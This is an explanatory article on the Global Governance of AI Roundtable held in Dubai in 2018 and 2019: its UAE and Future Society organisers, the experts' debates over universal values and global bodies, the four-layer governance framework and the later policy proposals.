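# The Global Governance of AI Roundtable at the World Government Summit in Dubai

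## The hosts and organisers, and what they wanted

The Global Governance of AI Roundtable (GGAR) was an invitation-only meeting of experts on the rules and institutions that artificial intelligence might need. It met twice in Dubai, on 10 February 2018 and in February 2019, alongside the World Government Summit, a yearly event that the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) organises for officials from around the world. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, hosted it. The Future Society, a think tank then at the Harvard Kennedy School, helped to organise it and may have done most of the work. Almost 100 people came to the first meeting, and *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (Havrda, 2019) gives a figure of 250 for the second. The event was also called the Global AI Governance Forum, as in *Dr Sarah Dillon to Chair Expert Group on Narratives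 of Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Cambridge notice about the second meeting.

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and norms that steer how people develop and use AI. In 2018 the field was small. In a research agenda, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, described the global problem of devising norms, policies and institutions that make the development and use of advanced AI as beneficial as possible. The institute added that government and business leaders were already asking for guidance, but scholars had paid the subject almost no attention.

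### The summit, the strategy and the minister

The World Governments Summit, as the event is now called, dates its founding to 2013, under Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai. The first edition lasted two days, drew over 3,000 people and had "Leading Government Services" as its theme, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. The event was called the Government Summit until the 2016 edition, when "World" was added. In Emirates 24/7's *It's 'World Government Summit'*, Mohammed Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, said the new name reflected a wish for a larger international role and closer ties with bodies such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The summit describes itself as a global non-profit organisation, but Al Gergawi chaired its organising committee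 while serving as a minister. The Government of Dubai Media Office reported an edition in February 2026 and has announced the next for February 2027.

AI was on the summit's programme by 2016, when the organisers promised a report on the subject with The Economist and an exhibition on robotics and AI. It became national policy in October 2017, when Sheikh Mohammed announced the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence. The official notice, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is mostly about using AI inside government to predict traffic accidents, streamline transactions, and save as much as half of some costs by cutting paperwork. It mentions rules twice, both times briefly. Sheikh Mohammed wanted the country to be a major hub for AI "techniques and legislation", and the strategy was to produce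 a legal framework for people and machines working together.

Al Olama, then 27, was appointed within the week in a cabinet reshuffle. GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence* gives his previous job as deputy director of future development in the Prime Minister's Office, and adds that he was managing director of the World Government Summit. He was therefore already running the summit when he became the minister who would host the roundtable, which helps to explain how a ministry less than four months old could put an international meeting on the summit's calendar. He has kept the AI portfolio since. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, records that his remit grew in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work.

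The UAE government had announced an interest in worldwide AI rules before the roundtable met. In November 2017 the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the Davos meetings, gathered its expert councils in Dubai. Al Gergawi told them that the UAE would develop "global protocols" for AI in partnership with the Forum, and called his country "the world's largest lab for your ideas". The World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils Ends with Pledge* (2017) also records that the Forum's council on AI and robotics agreed to advise Al Olama's new ministry informally. GGAR came three months later and fits the same pattern, with the UAE providing a venue and political backing for the ideas of foreign experts.

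### What the UAE hoped to gain

The UAE government gave its fullest account of its aims in the *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, which it wrote between the two roundtables. GGAR appears under the last of the strategy's eight objectives, to "ensure strong governance and effective regulation". The government reasoned that AI develops faster than rules do and that governments everywhere are struggling with this, so a country that wants to can both learn from the best and take a leading part in regulation.

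The UAE is a small country with little AI research, but its government thought it could contribute practical experience. Ministries would run AI pilots, alone or with companies, and draw usable guidelines from them, which the UAE would then promote abroad. The government thought it was well placed to do this because the state is strong and owns much of the commercial sector, so it could test a product and the rules for it together. A UAE council on AI and blockchain would review the country's approach to data management, ethics and cybersecurity. The roundtable would bring in experts for the international work, and the government hoped it would evolve into an intergovernmental panel on AI.

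The same strategy also had economic aims. The government hoped for up to 335 billion dirhams in extra growth, and its first objective was to build a reputation as a destination for AI business. Al Olama wrote in his foreword that the UAE had used the February 2018 summit to announce three elements of its plan: a welcome for companies developing AI products, new education programmes, and "championing good governance". He counted better governance among the conditions for developing AI in the UAE and exporting it. A meeting of eminent experts in Dubai served these aims whatever the experts recommended. The publication Tech Policy Press has since argued that the UAE uses AI to gain soft power and strengthen its brand as a modern state.

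Human rights groups have made the point about reputation more sharply, though none seems to have made it about GGAR itself. In November 2018, between the two roundtables, Human Rights Watch (2018) accused the organisers of another Dubai event, the World Tolerance Summit, of hypocrisy. That May, a UAE court had sentenced Ahmed Mansoor, a prominent human rights defender, to ten years in prison for offences related to free speech. The academic Nasser bin-Ghaith was serving ten years on charges that included peaceful criticism of the UAE and Egyptian authorities. When the UAE hosted the COP28 climate talks five years later, Human Rights Watch (2023) warned delegates that the authorities might intercept their text messages and scan their network traffic, and argued that negotiators who cannot communicate without fear are unlikely to reach an ambitious result. Human Rights Watch's *World Report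 2026* (2026) describes hosting global events as part of a long-term strategy to improve the country's image.

The closest thing to a criticism of the UAE as a host for AI discussions is about a later event. In *The BRIDGE Summit and the Paradox of Digital Freedom in the UAE*, the advocacy group ECDHR contrasted the summit's promotion of innovation in media and AI with the state's use of AI surveillance. That objection is also relevant to GGAR, because any set of AI rules has to deal with surveillance. Under Objective 8, the UAE government wrote about ethics, data and cybersecurity but did not mention surveillance or free expression.

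### The Future Society and its Civic Debate

The Future Society called itself a "think-and-do tank" on the impact and governance of emerging technologies. It ran its AI work through a programme called the AI Initiative, which dates from 2015 according to the Foresight Institute's *Cyrus Hodes*. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes co-founded the Initiative. Miailhe was president of The Future Society, and Hodes was the Initiative's director when GGAR first met.

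Before GGAR, the organisation's largest project on the subject was the Global Civic Debate, a seven-month discussion on a moderated online forum in five languages, accompanied by 21 events. The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports about 2,200 participants, 702 of whom wrote something. The 17 partners included the engineering association IEEE, the French data protection authority, the research arm of the Chinese company Tencent, and the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

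The organisers drew four groups of recommendations from the discussion. They wanted better expertise inside government, including a scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change; a global data exchange; and preparations for unemployment, such as lifelong training. On global governance, they favoured a mixture of soft law (non-binding industry guidelines, codes of conduct and technical standards) and hard law (regulation and treaties). They suggested exploring treaties on the flow of data, the use of autonomous drones and the deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Future Society wanted both kinds of law because they take different lengths of time to put in place and involve different people.

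Participants also worried about machines more capable than any that existed at the time. The usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre and another partner in the debate, has used a similar concept, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that, unaided, matches an average human across most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. The organisers concluded that if machines move towards general intelligence, people will have to discuss humanity's role.

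The Future Society later presented the debate as groundwork for GGAR. Its workshop proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, described the debate and then introduced the roundtable with the words "Building on this". The claim has some basis, since The Future Society ran the debate and helped to run the roundtable. H5, a legal technology company, was also a partner in the debate, and its chief executive, Nicolas Economou, chaired the roundtable's committee on AI in the law. But the timing limits how much the debate can have contributed. The Future Society dated its summary of the findings September 2018, seven months after the first roundtable, and listed GGAR there among the ways of carrying the work forward. Experts in Dubai that February could have drawn on the discussion up to that point, but not on the published conclusions.

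In the workshop proposal, The Future Society credited participants with more than 3,300 policy proposals. That figure almost certainly counts votes as proposals, because the organisation's own summary lists 1,291 written proposals and 2,074 votes, for a total of 3,365 "contributions".

### Who led

The Future Society's February 2018 press release about the first meeting, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI*, says that the minister led the event and that its AI Initiative "was invited to contribute" to the organisation and deliberations. The later workshop proposal to the Internet Governance Forum gives The Future Society a larger role, stating that it "led the organisation" of the roundtable, which the minister had commissioned.

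These accounts can both be true. A minister can lead an event politically, choosing to hold it and lending it his name, while a contractor finds the experts and writes the agenda. Even in the press release, The Future Society named the UAE and the AI Initiative together as the parties "organizing the roundtable". Some of the difference also comes from the purpose of each text, since The Future Society had reason to play down its part when publicly thanking its host and to play it up when applying for a conference slot. The proposal adds the word "commissioned", which suggests a client and a supplier, but The Future Society did not say in either text whether the ministry paid it.

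In September 2018 The Future Society wrote that it was developing GGAR "in partnership" with the UAE government, as a yearly event. In an undated description of itself, it said it had organised the 2018 and 2019 meetings and did not mention a partner. Dan Faggella, the head of the research firm Emerj, credited the IEEE and The Future Society with organising the roundtable in 2019. The UAE government did not mention The Future Society when it described the first roundtable in its national strategy.

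Hodes moved from the organisers to the host government. In the press release he spoke as director of the AI Initiative and praised the "visionary leadership" of the UAE and its minister. The workshop proposal lists him among the speakers as a government representative in the Asia-Pacific group. He held a government post by September 2018 at the latest. A biographical note from that month, *Cyrus Hodes* (2018), describes him as an adviser to Al Olama in the Prime Minister's Office, responsible for work on the international governance of AI, and lists his management of the AI Initiative as a past role. He was also a partner in a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invested in young AI companies.

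Hodes's move led to a third account of who led the roundtables. *Cyrus Hodes*, a profile from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, where he later became a fellow, says that he led them as the minister's adviser. This fits the second meeting, which took place after his move, better than the first, since he used only his AI Initiative title in the press release. In any case, by 2019 the official in charge of the UAE's work on AI governance was a co-founder of the programme that had helped to organise GGAR, so the outside organiser and the host were no longer fully separate.

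### Was it the world's first?

The Future Society announced the 2018 meeting as the "World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI". Four months earlier, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs had made a similar claim, calling the country's AI strategy the first of its kind in the world. However, the government's later strategy cites a White House strategy on AI from 2016.

International meetings had already discussed how to steer AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI, covering research, ethics and long-term risks. That June the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, held a three-day summit in Geneva with other UN bodies as partners. The summit's report, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017),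 includes a chapter on ethics and the results of 16 working groups. A defender of the Dubai claim could answer that Asilomar was a private conference about principles, and that the Geneva summit was mainly about using AI for good.

That answer does not work for a smaller event, the roundtable on AI and governance that Digital Asia Hub, a research group, convened at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva in December 2017. Digital Asia Hub's *IGF Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and Governance* describes a 90-minute session with a keynote speech. It was an international discussion billed as being about AI governance, held at a UN forum about two months before GGAR. Digital Asia Hub had earlier held what it called a global roundtable on AI and trust, at a conference of privacy regulators in Hong Kong.

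The claim is therefore false as The Future Society worded it. GGAR may still have been the first full-day international meeting that a national government called specifically to produce recommendations on the global governance of AI, since none of these earlier gatherings fits that description.

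## The first meeting in February 2018 and its report

The first roundtable was a one-day, closed-door meeting on Saturday 10 February 2018, the day before the main summit opened. The only journalists known to have attended worked for Futurism, a technology news site that published three reports on the meeting and advertised its "exclusive access". Participants discussed one topic at a time in panels. There was also at least one committee, on AI in the law, led by Nicolas Economou of H5. According to The Future Society, participants considered the practical side of using AI in transport, healthcare, energy, finance and the legal system.

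The organisers wanted a roadmap that governments everywhere could adopt. Al Olama opened the day by telling participants that they were "going to change history". He compared AI to the threat that led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and said the stakes were now higher.

Futurism later added a note to one of its reports clarifying that quotes from the event were non-attributable. Under such a rule, people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. This lets officials and employees speak without committing their government or company, but it also makes their arguments harder to judge. Readers can't tell, for example, whether a panellist who warned against making AI too open worked for a company with products to protect. Futurism did name Al Olama, who gave an opening speech, and John C. Havens, who ran an IEEE programme on the ethics of AI and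 said during a break that action "has to happen now".

### Who attended

Futurism reported over 50 participants and The Future Society almost 100. Both can be true, since "over 50" sets no upper limit. Both organisations described the people they counted, in nearly identical words, as "the world's foremost thinkers, leaders, and practitioners of AI", so Futurism probably took its wording, and perhaps its number, from material the organisers handed out before the event. The higher figure may include late acceptances, or officials whom nobody had counted as experts. Without a public list of participants, "almost 100" is the better estimate because it came from people who knew the guest list.

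Besides Havens, Futurism named five guests: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who funds research on the risks of advanced AI; Francesca Rossi of IBM; Anima Anandkumar of Amazon; and Sui Yang Phang, whose affiliation it did not give. It also listed staff of IBM Watson, Microsoft, Facebook, OpenAI, Amazon AI, the smart-home company Nest and the self-driving car company Drive.ai, as well as the governments of Italy, France, Estonia, Canada, Russia, Singapore, Australia and the UAE. The IEEE, the OECD and the United Nations also sent people.

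These guests are easy to confuse with the speakers at the summit itself, and Russell spoke at both. TradeArabia's *AI's opportunities, limitations in focus at summit* (2018) also quotes Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, but no source places either of them at the roundtable. The World Government Summit's *Shaping Future Governments* (2018) lists Ángel Gurría, then the OECD's secretary-general, on the next day's programme. The OECD was represented at the roundtable, though not necessarily by him.

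### Futurism's link to Dubai

Nearly everything known about the discussions comes from Futurism, which had a partner in Dubai. In March 2016 the Dubai Museum of the Future Foundation launched Mostaqbal, an Arabic portal for science and technology news, according to Dubai Chronicle's *Dubai Museum of the Future Foundation launches 'Mostaqbal Portal'* (2016). The English content was on futurism.com, according to The National's *Museum of the Future launches science and technology portal in Arabic*. The Dubai Future Foundation's undated web page *Mostaqbal* describes the portal as a partnership with Futurism. Futurism had exclusive access to the roundtable, and the museum foundation's managing director, Mohammed Al Gergawi, was also the minister who chaired the summit's organising committee.

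The partnership was probably still running when the roundtable met. AREA 2071's *Dubai Future Foundation's Knowledge Platforms Reach More Than 400 Million Users Worldwide* (April 2018) lists 4.5 million Facebook fans for Mostaqbal but does not mention Futurism. Futurism did not disclose the connection in any of its three reports.

The reports flatter the event, calling its goal "noble" and its guests some of the most powerful minds in the world. But the reporter also described despair in the room and a day that ended with few clear answers. Someone writing only to please Dubai would have left that out, so the account of the disagreements deserves more trust than the praise.

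### What the participants disagreed about

One panel discussed how to write rules for AI, and a panellist began by suggesting that this should be fairly easy because values are universal. Futurism reports that he said, "Ethics is one. Right? There are not ten," and pointed out that nobody thinks killing is good. Others disagreed at once. One replied that people have very different views of privacy and that nations disagree about the rights of women and minorities. Most of the room seems to have agreed with that reply.

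These two panellists were partly talking about different things. Almost everyone accepts a rule such as "do not kill", but it is too general for an engineer to design from. Designers do need answers to privacy questions, such as whether a city may run face recognition on its cameras, and countries disagree on these.

Another panellist proposed a compromise in which Western nations would adopt one set of policies and Eastern nations another, and the two groups would then look for common ground. This would reduce the number of negotiating parties, but it assumes that the nations in each group agree with each other. Western nations differed on privacy. The European Union was about to apply a strict data protection law, while one participant thought it was already too late to govern people's data in the United States. Others doubted that any grouping would help while the parties had competing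 goals, such as preserving jobs, satisfying investors and protecting the environment. One man said that "all of these talks are just B.S." until people decided what they valued.

One participant then asked which body would take charge, given how many international organisations already existed. Another answered that a single global hub was not possible yet and that countries should simply cooperate more. When pressed, he conceded that one body would have some benefits, but said "it's just too early". A third agreed, saying that common standards would be premature because so much research was unfinished. Al Olama and Havens, however, had expressed urgency, and the remark about American data suggests that practices can become too entrenched to change while governments wait. According to Futurism, the general view was that the world was a long way from a global arrangement.

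During this exchange a participant questioned whether the group had any right to speak for the world. He did not know how many people present came from the global south, and said, "We are blessed with one person from Japan, but we're mostly all western." The companies and governments that Futurism named as attending support his point. All seven companies were American, and five of the eight governments were Western. None came from China, India, Africa or Latin America, although Futurism did not claim that its list was complete. The Future Society counted experts from over 20 countries, but most of those countries could have been European. The objection matters most for the dispute over values, since a mostly Western group could not find out whether its values were universal by discussing them among its own members.

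Futurism also reported an argument about whether every state needs an AI minister. Participants agreed that governments were too slow, and one proposed "a minister of AI like Dubai does". Others thought the same reasoning would justify ministers for many other subjects, asked whether there should then be a minister of DNA, and preferred smaller, more specific measures. The DNA comparison is not very strong, because governments do appoint ministers for subjects that cut across departments, such as the environment. A better objection is that creating the post does not determine what the minister should do.

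Some panellists suggested using public money to speed up AI development, and others feared that government would lose oversight if industry moved even faster. Someone then proposed complete open access to put everyone on a level footing, but the reply was that this would also help people who wanted to do harm. Futurism does not specify whether the speakers meant research papers, software, trained models or data, and the risks of openness differ between these. The panel agreed as a compromise that governments should fund only specific tasks and open up only specific things. Futurism's reporter thought the "most intuitive answer" to the question of who would choose was the AI minister, but this was the reporter's own conclusion, and it suited the host.

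Futurism also reported some agreement among participants that nobody can stop scientific progress and that banned research moves out of sight. They wanted governments to encourage the research with the most benefit and least risk, and to invest heavily in AI so that they could keep up with companies and anticipate problems. One man disagreed, arguing that regulation can work, since people had chosen not to modify human genomes. The reporter objected that China regulated gene editing weakly and that trials were already under way. The example partly supports both positions, since many countries held back while some work went ahead where the rules were looser.

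### The Summary Report

The organisers wrote up the discussions in the "Summary Report - Dubai Global Governance of AI Roundtable". The full text does not seem to be publicly available, but an overview that the organisers wrote for participants in the second meeting gives its main points. Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, attached that overview to his report on the trip.

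The organisers sorted the insights from 2018 into four groups:

- **A workable system of governance.** It should rest on human values. The open questions were which values to uphold globally, how many of them, and who has the legitimacy to make rules on that basis.
- **Human intervention.** Some human agency is essential, but how much people intervene will vary with the type of system and over time. Society also needs to prepare for widespread use of AI.
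- **Measurement.** People without technical training should be able to understand measures of how well AI works. Measures of its impact should go beyond GDP to include citizens' well-being.
- **Approaches to governance.** These were regulatory sandboxes, data exchanges, digital identity, government-sponsored evaluations, and the use of AI in public services.

The report includes the argument about universal values, but only as a question. The arguments about AI ministers, open access and a single global body are not among these points, except to the extent that the question of legitimacy covers the last. Futurism had also described discussion of banning some AI research and of whether people could ever take power back from a sentient AI, but the overview's summary of 2018 includes neither.

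### Four layers, from values to software

The most developed idea in the overview is a four-layer framework, which the organisers offered as a way to deal with changing values. Central values are at the top, followed by general principles, policy instruments and implementation tools. Economou used almost the same list that spring in a talk at an International Monetary Fund forum, according to a summary in Diplomatic Courier, a global affairs magazine. He asked which central values AI should advance, and which principles, policies, technical standards and codes of practice a framework should contain. He may well have helped to devise the layers.

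For example (this one is not from the Summary Report), judges might use software to help them decide whether to release defendants before trial. The software would compare each defendant with past cases and flag some as likely to commit another crime.

| Layer | The organisers' description | Illustration: software in a bail hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Central values | People are equal in fundamental rights, dignity and freedom to flourish | A defendant's liberty must not depend on the group he or she belongs to |
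| General principles | Ethics | A person makes the decision, and the defendant can challenge the reasons |
| Policy instruments | Norms and legislation | A law requires judges to give their own written reasons and show the defence what the software used |
| Implementation tools | Standards, codes of practice, technical controls | A standard limits how far error rates may differ between groups, and the software hides its flag until the judge has noted a first view |

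Each step down gives clearer instructions and leaves more room for local variation. Two countries could share the value and the principle but pass different laws, and either could update its technical standard without reopening a debate about dignity. Rules could therefore be both global and, in Economou's phrase, "culturally adaptive". But this does not help much with the objection from the panel, because countries that disagree about the rights of women and minorities disagree at the top layer, about values.

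The layers are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Suppose the software assesses 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, and that 400 people in Group A and 200 in Group B would offend again if released. In both groups, it flags three-quarters of those people, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct. In Group A, it therefore flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is a third of the 600 who would not have offended again. In Group B, it flags 250 people, 100 of them wrongly, which is one in eight of the 800 who would not have offended again.

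The software is fair by one test, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but unfair by another, because a harmless defendant in Group A is more than two and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group. Unless the predictions become perfect, the developers can remove that gap only by making flags more reliable in one group than in the other, or by catching a larger share of future offenders in one group. Whoever writes the technical standard therefore has to decide what equality means, which in this framework is a question for the top layer.

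Economou was concerned with how far societies should let machines make decisions that affect people. His committee may have discussed such cases, but the overview does not record separate findings from it. *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*, the World Government Summit's notice for the second meeting, still described the layered framework as something GGAR "is developing".

### Sandboxes, data exchanges and evaluations

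A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product that existing rules forbid or do not cover. A company applies to the regulator, and the two agree on limits, such as the number of customers, the length of the trial and the conditions for stopping it. The company then runs the product and reports the results, after which the regulator can license the product, change the rules or refuse. The trial gives the regulator evidence before it writes a law. But a small trial can miss harms that appear only when millions of people use the product, and a regulator that works closely with a company may become too friendly to it.

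The organisers wanted sandboxes to "monitor and control" experiments. Dubai had something similar in its Regulations Lab, or RegLab, but an interview in The Buzz Business' *Bringing the future forward* describes its purpose as providing regulations that favour innovation. Financial regulators were using sandboxes before GGAR met. By 2025, researchers had mapped 66 sandbox initiatives, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Launch Event Summary ICC* (2025), though cross-border collaboration was still at an early stage.

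A data exchange would let people decide who may use information about them. A patient could, for example, allow researchers to use her hospital scans to train a diagnostic system. The exchange would check that the permission was genuine, give the researchers access for that purpose only, and keep a record. She could later withdraw her permission. Digital identity probably appears next to data exchanges in the overview because the exchange has to verify the identity of the person giving permission.

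The organisers hoped that exchanges would give individuals control and create richer, more diverse pools of data. These aims can conflict, because the data become less diverse if some groups refuse more often than others. A patient who withdraws after the system has been trained also cannot easily remove what it learned from her scans.

In a government-sponsored evaluation, a public body chooses a task and a way to score it, and prepares test cases that developers have not seen. Developers submit their systems, and the body runs them all on the same cases and publishes the scores. A court buying the bail software could then compare products without relying on the sellers' claims. But the scores would apply only to cases like those in the test, so software that did well on records from one city might do badly on records from another.

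Sandboxes and evaluations were the recommendations closest to usable. A regulator could have started either by copying existing practice, although the overview does not specify who should run them, for which products or with what funding. Data exchanges would first have needed laws on consent and liability. Using AI to give citizens easier access to information was also practical, but it is more a use of AI than a way of governing it. The other points were too general to act on. For example, the overview states that "a level of human agency is essential" without specifying the level, and the organisers did not name a measure of well-being to use alongside GDP. The full report may have been more precise.

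The organisers also recommended five topics for further study:

- **Education:** teaching policymakers and citizens about the risks of AI, and redesigning curricula.
- **Trust:** building confidence in AI in fields such as medicine, law and finance.
- **Privacy:** balancing data protection against the data needs of vital services.
- **Competence:** making sure that the people who put AI to use have the right skills.
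- **Bias:** measuring, preventing and correcting unfair results from algorithms.

The entry on trust includes the aim to "foster public acceptance" of AI, which presupposes that the systems would deserve it. In the bail example, the public would have good reason to withhold acceptance until someone had tested the error rates. The organisers seem to have found the 2018 results too abstract, since they set out to produce "more implementable" solutions in 2019.

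## The second meeting in February 2019

The organisers wanted more practical results than in 2018, so they planned for participants to start work months before the meeting. According to their overview in Juárez Mojica's report, they were drafting background papers to give everyone the same starting point. Each of the 14 topics had its own expert group. After a welcome call in October 2018, each group would hold one round of calls to comment on its paper and choose the most pressing questions, and another around the new year to prepare for Dubai.

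| Cluster | Topics |
|---|---|
| Mapping the rise of AI and its governance | Current technology and where it may lead; geopolitics; agile governance; interpretable and explainable AI |
| Governing AI in different contexts | Development of AGI; building capability for "smart" governance; developing countries; courts and legal practice |
| AI for the SDGs, and "IP AI" | From a data commons to an AI commons; international cooperation on governance; AI for the SDGs |
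| Making AI work for everyone | Safe and secure AI, and cybersecurity; economic and social impact; trust and AI narratives |

The SDGs are the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. "IP AI" probably refers to an international panel on AI, which the UAE government hoped GGAR would become. The University of Cambridge announced that Sarah Dillon would chair a group on underrepresented AI narratives, meaning stories about AI from cultures and periods that are often left out of public discussion.

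Each participant was to discuss four topics, one from each cluster. With 250 people, an average topic would have had about 70 participants, too many for one conversation, and the expert groups did split into subcommittees. Dan Faggella of Emerj (2019) remembered dozens of tables over three or four sessions of about an hour each. In 2018, participants had discussed one topic at a time. The new format covered far more subjects, but each person had only about an hour for each and heard only a small part of the discussion.

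The figure of 250 may be slightly too high for the roundtable itself. On 9 February, the day before the roundtable, Emirates 24/7's *UAE leads data sharing platform to deploy AI* (2019) gave 250 as the total for the "Global AI Governance Forum". The summit's programme used that name for several days of AI meetings, including one of OECD experts, so the organisers may have counted everyone they invited that week.

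Three participants wrote about the discussions: Faggella, Juárez Mojica and Marek Havrda, the policy director of the AI company GoodAI. None of them mentions the preparatory calls or the background papers. Each sat at only a few tables, so the proposals they describe are not conclusions of the roundtable as a whole.

### Three objectives

The organisers' first objective was to gather information on AI technology, its social and economic effects, and government policies around the world. They then wanted to turn this into a governance framework, policy options and practical guidelines for the UAE to use "as a pioneer in the field" and for other governments. Finally, they wanted GGAR to serve as "the world's authoritative forum" for discussing AI governance and developing policies. Havrda published a similar list of objectives, but it does not mention the UAE.

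The last aim was by far the hardest. The OECD can claim to speak for its member governments, and a technical standard gains authority when companies adopt it. GGAR had no member states and chose its own guests. The organisers' answer was to meet every year and keep up a broad, inclusive dialogue. The World Government Summit went further and promised a framework with "international legitimacy", but did not explain where this would come from.

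In 2018, participants had asked whether a mostly Western group could speak for the world. Whether the 2019 group was more representative is unclear from the known guest list. The topics dealt more with developing countries than in 2018, and Juárez Mojica came from Mexico. But Faggella, who wrote of thinkers "from all over the world", named only Western institutions: Oxford, Berkeley, Stanford, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and OpenAI.

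GGAR also had rivals for the role. Faggella was pleased to see organisations such as the IEEE and The Future Society working together, but he doubted the cooperation would last. Once their recommendations began to shape regulation, he expected the groups to fight over whose ideas each country or region would adopt.

### The IEEE's day

The organisers planned a two-day programme and gave one day to the IEEE. The IEEE was to present the third version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guide to building autonomous and intelligent systems with human well-being as the priority, and then hold a session on well-being.

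The World Government Summit (2019) put these meetings on its agenda for Saturday 9 February. A working group on *Ethically Aligned Design* had three hours in the morning. In the afternoon the IEEE held a plenary with the Council on Extended Intelligence, which its standards arm and the MIT Media Lab were setting up. The session notice, World Government Summit's *Council on Extended Intelligence and IEEE Plenary* (2019), describes the council's wish for measures of prosperity that put people and the planet before profit and productivity. The plenary was probably the planned session on well-being. It also took up the 2018 recommendation to look beyond GDP when measuring AI's effects.

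The IEEE launched the guide on 25 March, more than six weeks after the meeting, following a three-year process in which it had released two earlier versions for comment, according to CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019). People in Dubai can therefore have had only an advance look. A notice in the guide, *Ethically Aligned Design*, attributes its views to the authors and not necessarily to the IEEE.

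Some experts missed the morning session because the OECD's group, to which Juárez Mojica belonged, was meeting at the same time. He had, however, attended a meeting on Friday afternoon between the IEEE and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. He described its purpose as finding ways to work together on teaching ethics to students and engineers. The summit's notice, *A.I. Ethics Roundtable in Partnership with UNESCO & IEEE* (2019), gives the broader purpose of exchanging information and frameworks while UNESCO prepared to lead the UN's discussions of AI ethics.

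The IEEE's work and the roundtable also had contributors in common. Havrda contributed to both, according to a biography published by the OECD. Richard Mallah, who chaired the session on AGI, was on the founding team of the IEEE initiative that wrote the guide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Richard Mallah*. Agreement between GGAR and the IEEE would therefore be weaker evidence of a wide consensus than agreement between two separate groups of experts.

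### Standards, schools, cameras and drones

Juárez Mojica attended four tables, and only the one on smart governance had the same title as a planned topic. The others may have been subcommittees, or the organisers may have changed the programme after the calls.

His table on standards compared two approaches, one in which a regulator defines a standard itself and another in which it adopts one developed by researchers and companies. A regulator can more easily keep its own standard in line with public aims. People in industry usually know the technology better, but they may write a standard that suits their own products. Participants discussed both approaches as forms of light regulation, limited to what was essential so as not to hold back innovation.

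At the table on smart governance, participants presented government uses of AI, including smart-city projects in Singapore and an educational application in Finland. Juárez Mojica proposed adding security, arguing that crime was a concern in countries such as Mexico and that smart cameras might make cities safer and strengthen the rule of law. Police can also use these cameras to follow journalists or protesters, and whether they strengthen the rule of law depends on who controls the footage. He does not record any discussion of this risk.

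Participants at the education table asked whether teaching people for a world with AI was the duty of the state alone or of private bodies too. They thought societies would have to redefine education before choosing technology to fit it. They also worried that some countries would not get the technology, and suggested that developed countries might sponsor it. Faggella, who also joined a discussion of education, gave an example from India, where the government was looking at software to translate teaching materials into the country's many languages.

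The fourth table was about civilian drones, which would need air traffic controllers, places to land and park, communications equipment and perhaps a new public authority. Participants debated who should pay. Juárez Mojica suggested copying the way governments charge for radio frequencies. Just as a company pays for the right to use the 700 MHz band, a drone operator could pay for a flight licence, and the fees would fund the infrastructure and the authority. But the first operators need landing sites and controllers before there are enough operators to cover the cost, so a government or an investor would have to pay in advance.

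These discussions were closer to a regulator's daily work than most of what Futurism had reported from 2018, so the organisers got the practical approach they wanted in that respect. But the drone discussion in particular was more about transport infrastructure than AI, and all four seem to have produced options rather than recommendations.

### Protecting workers without changing labour law

Havrda chaired a subcommittee on gradual economic and social change. He thanked contributors from the trade union federation UNI Global Union, the accounting firm PwC, the IEEE and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, among others. One of their main conclusions was that governments could ease the move to automation through rules outside the labour market itself. He gave several examples but did not say how many people in the group supported each.

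A government could require a "human in the loop" in some person-to-person services, meaning that a person must take part in the work or approve what the machine does. Havrda described this as a consumer safety rule. A care home might use a robot to lift residents, but a trained carer would have to be present. The rule would protect the residents and keep some jobs. But if the robot became safer alone than with a carer, the rule would no longer make residents safer, and the home would be paying for a job that existed only because the law required it. The carer might also come to approve whatever the robot did as a formality.

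The "tax on attention" was based on the fact that people have at most about 16 waking hours a day. A government would charge companies for the time users spent on their products and online services. At one cent an hour, a video app with a million users who each watched for an hour a day would owe $10,000 a day. If the company gave them the same benefit in 15 minutes, it would owe $2,500. Havrda thought a well-designed tax would push companies to offer more value per minute, using both better technology and more human workers.

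However, such a tax would be based on time spent, which is a poor guide to a service's value. An hour of an online university course would cost the provider as much as an hour of aimless scrolling. Exempting useful services would require officials to decide what counts as useful. The tax office would also need reliable records of how long people spend on each service, which could mean more tracking of users.

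The subcommittee also discussed a third proposal, which would let a company deduct the full cost of machines from its taxable profits at once if its investment plan included a clear plan for its people. Companies usually spread this deduction over several years. For a company that spends $1 million on machines with a ten-year life and pays tax at 20 per cent, the change would cut the first year's bill by $200,000 instead of $20,000. The total deduction would be the same, but the company would get the tax savings earlier. The main objection is that the state would be making automation cheaper to soften its effects. The policy would help workers only if someone checked that the company kept its promises to them, such as retraining.

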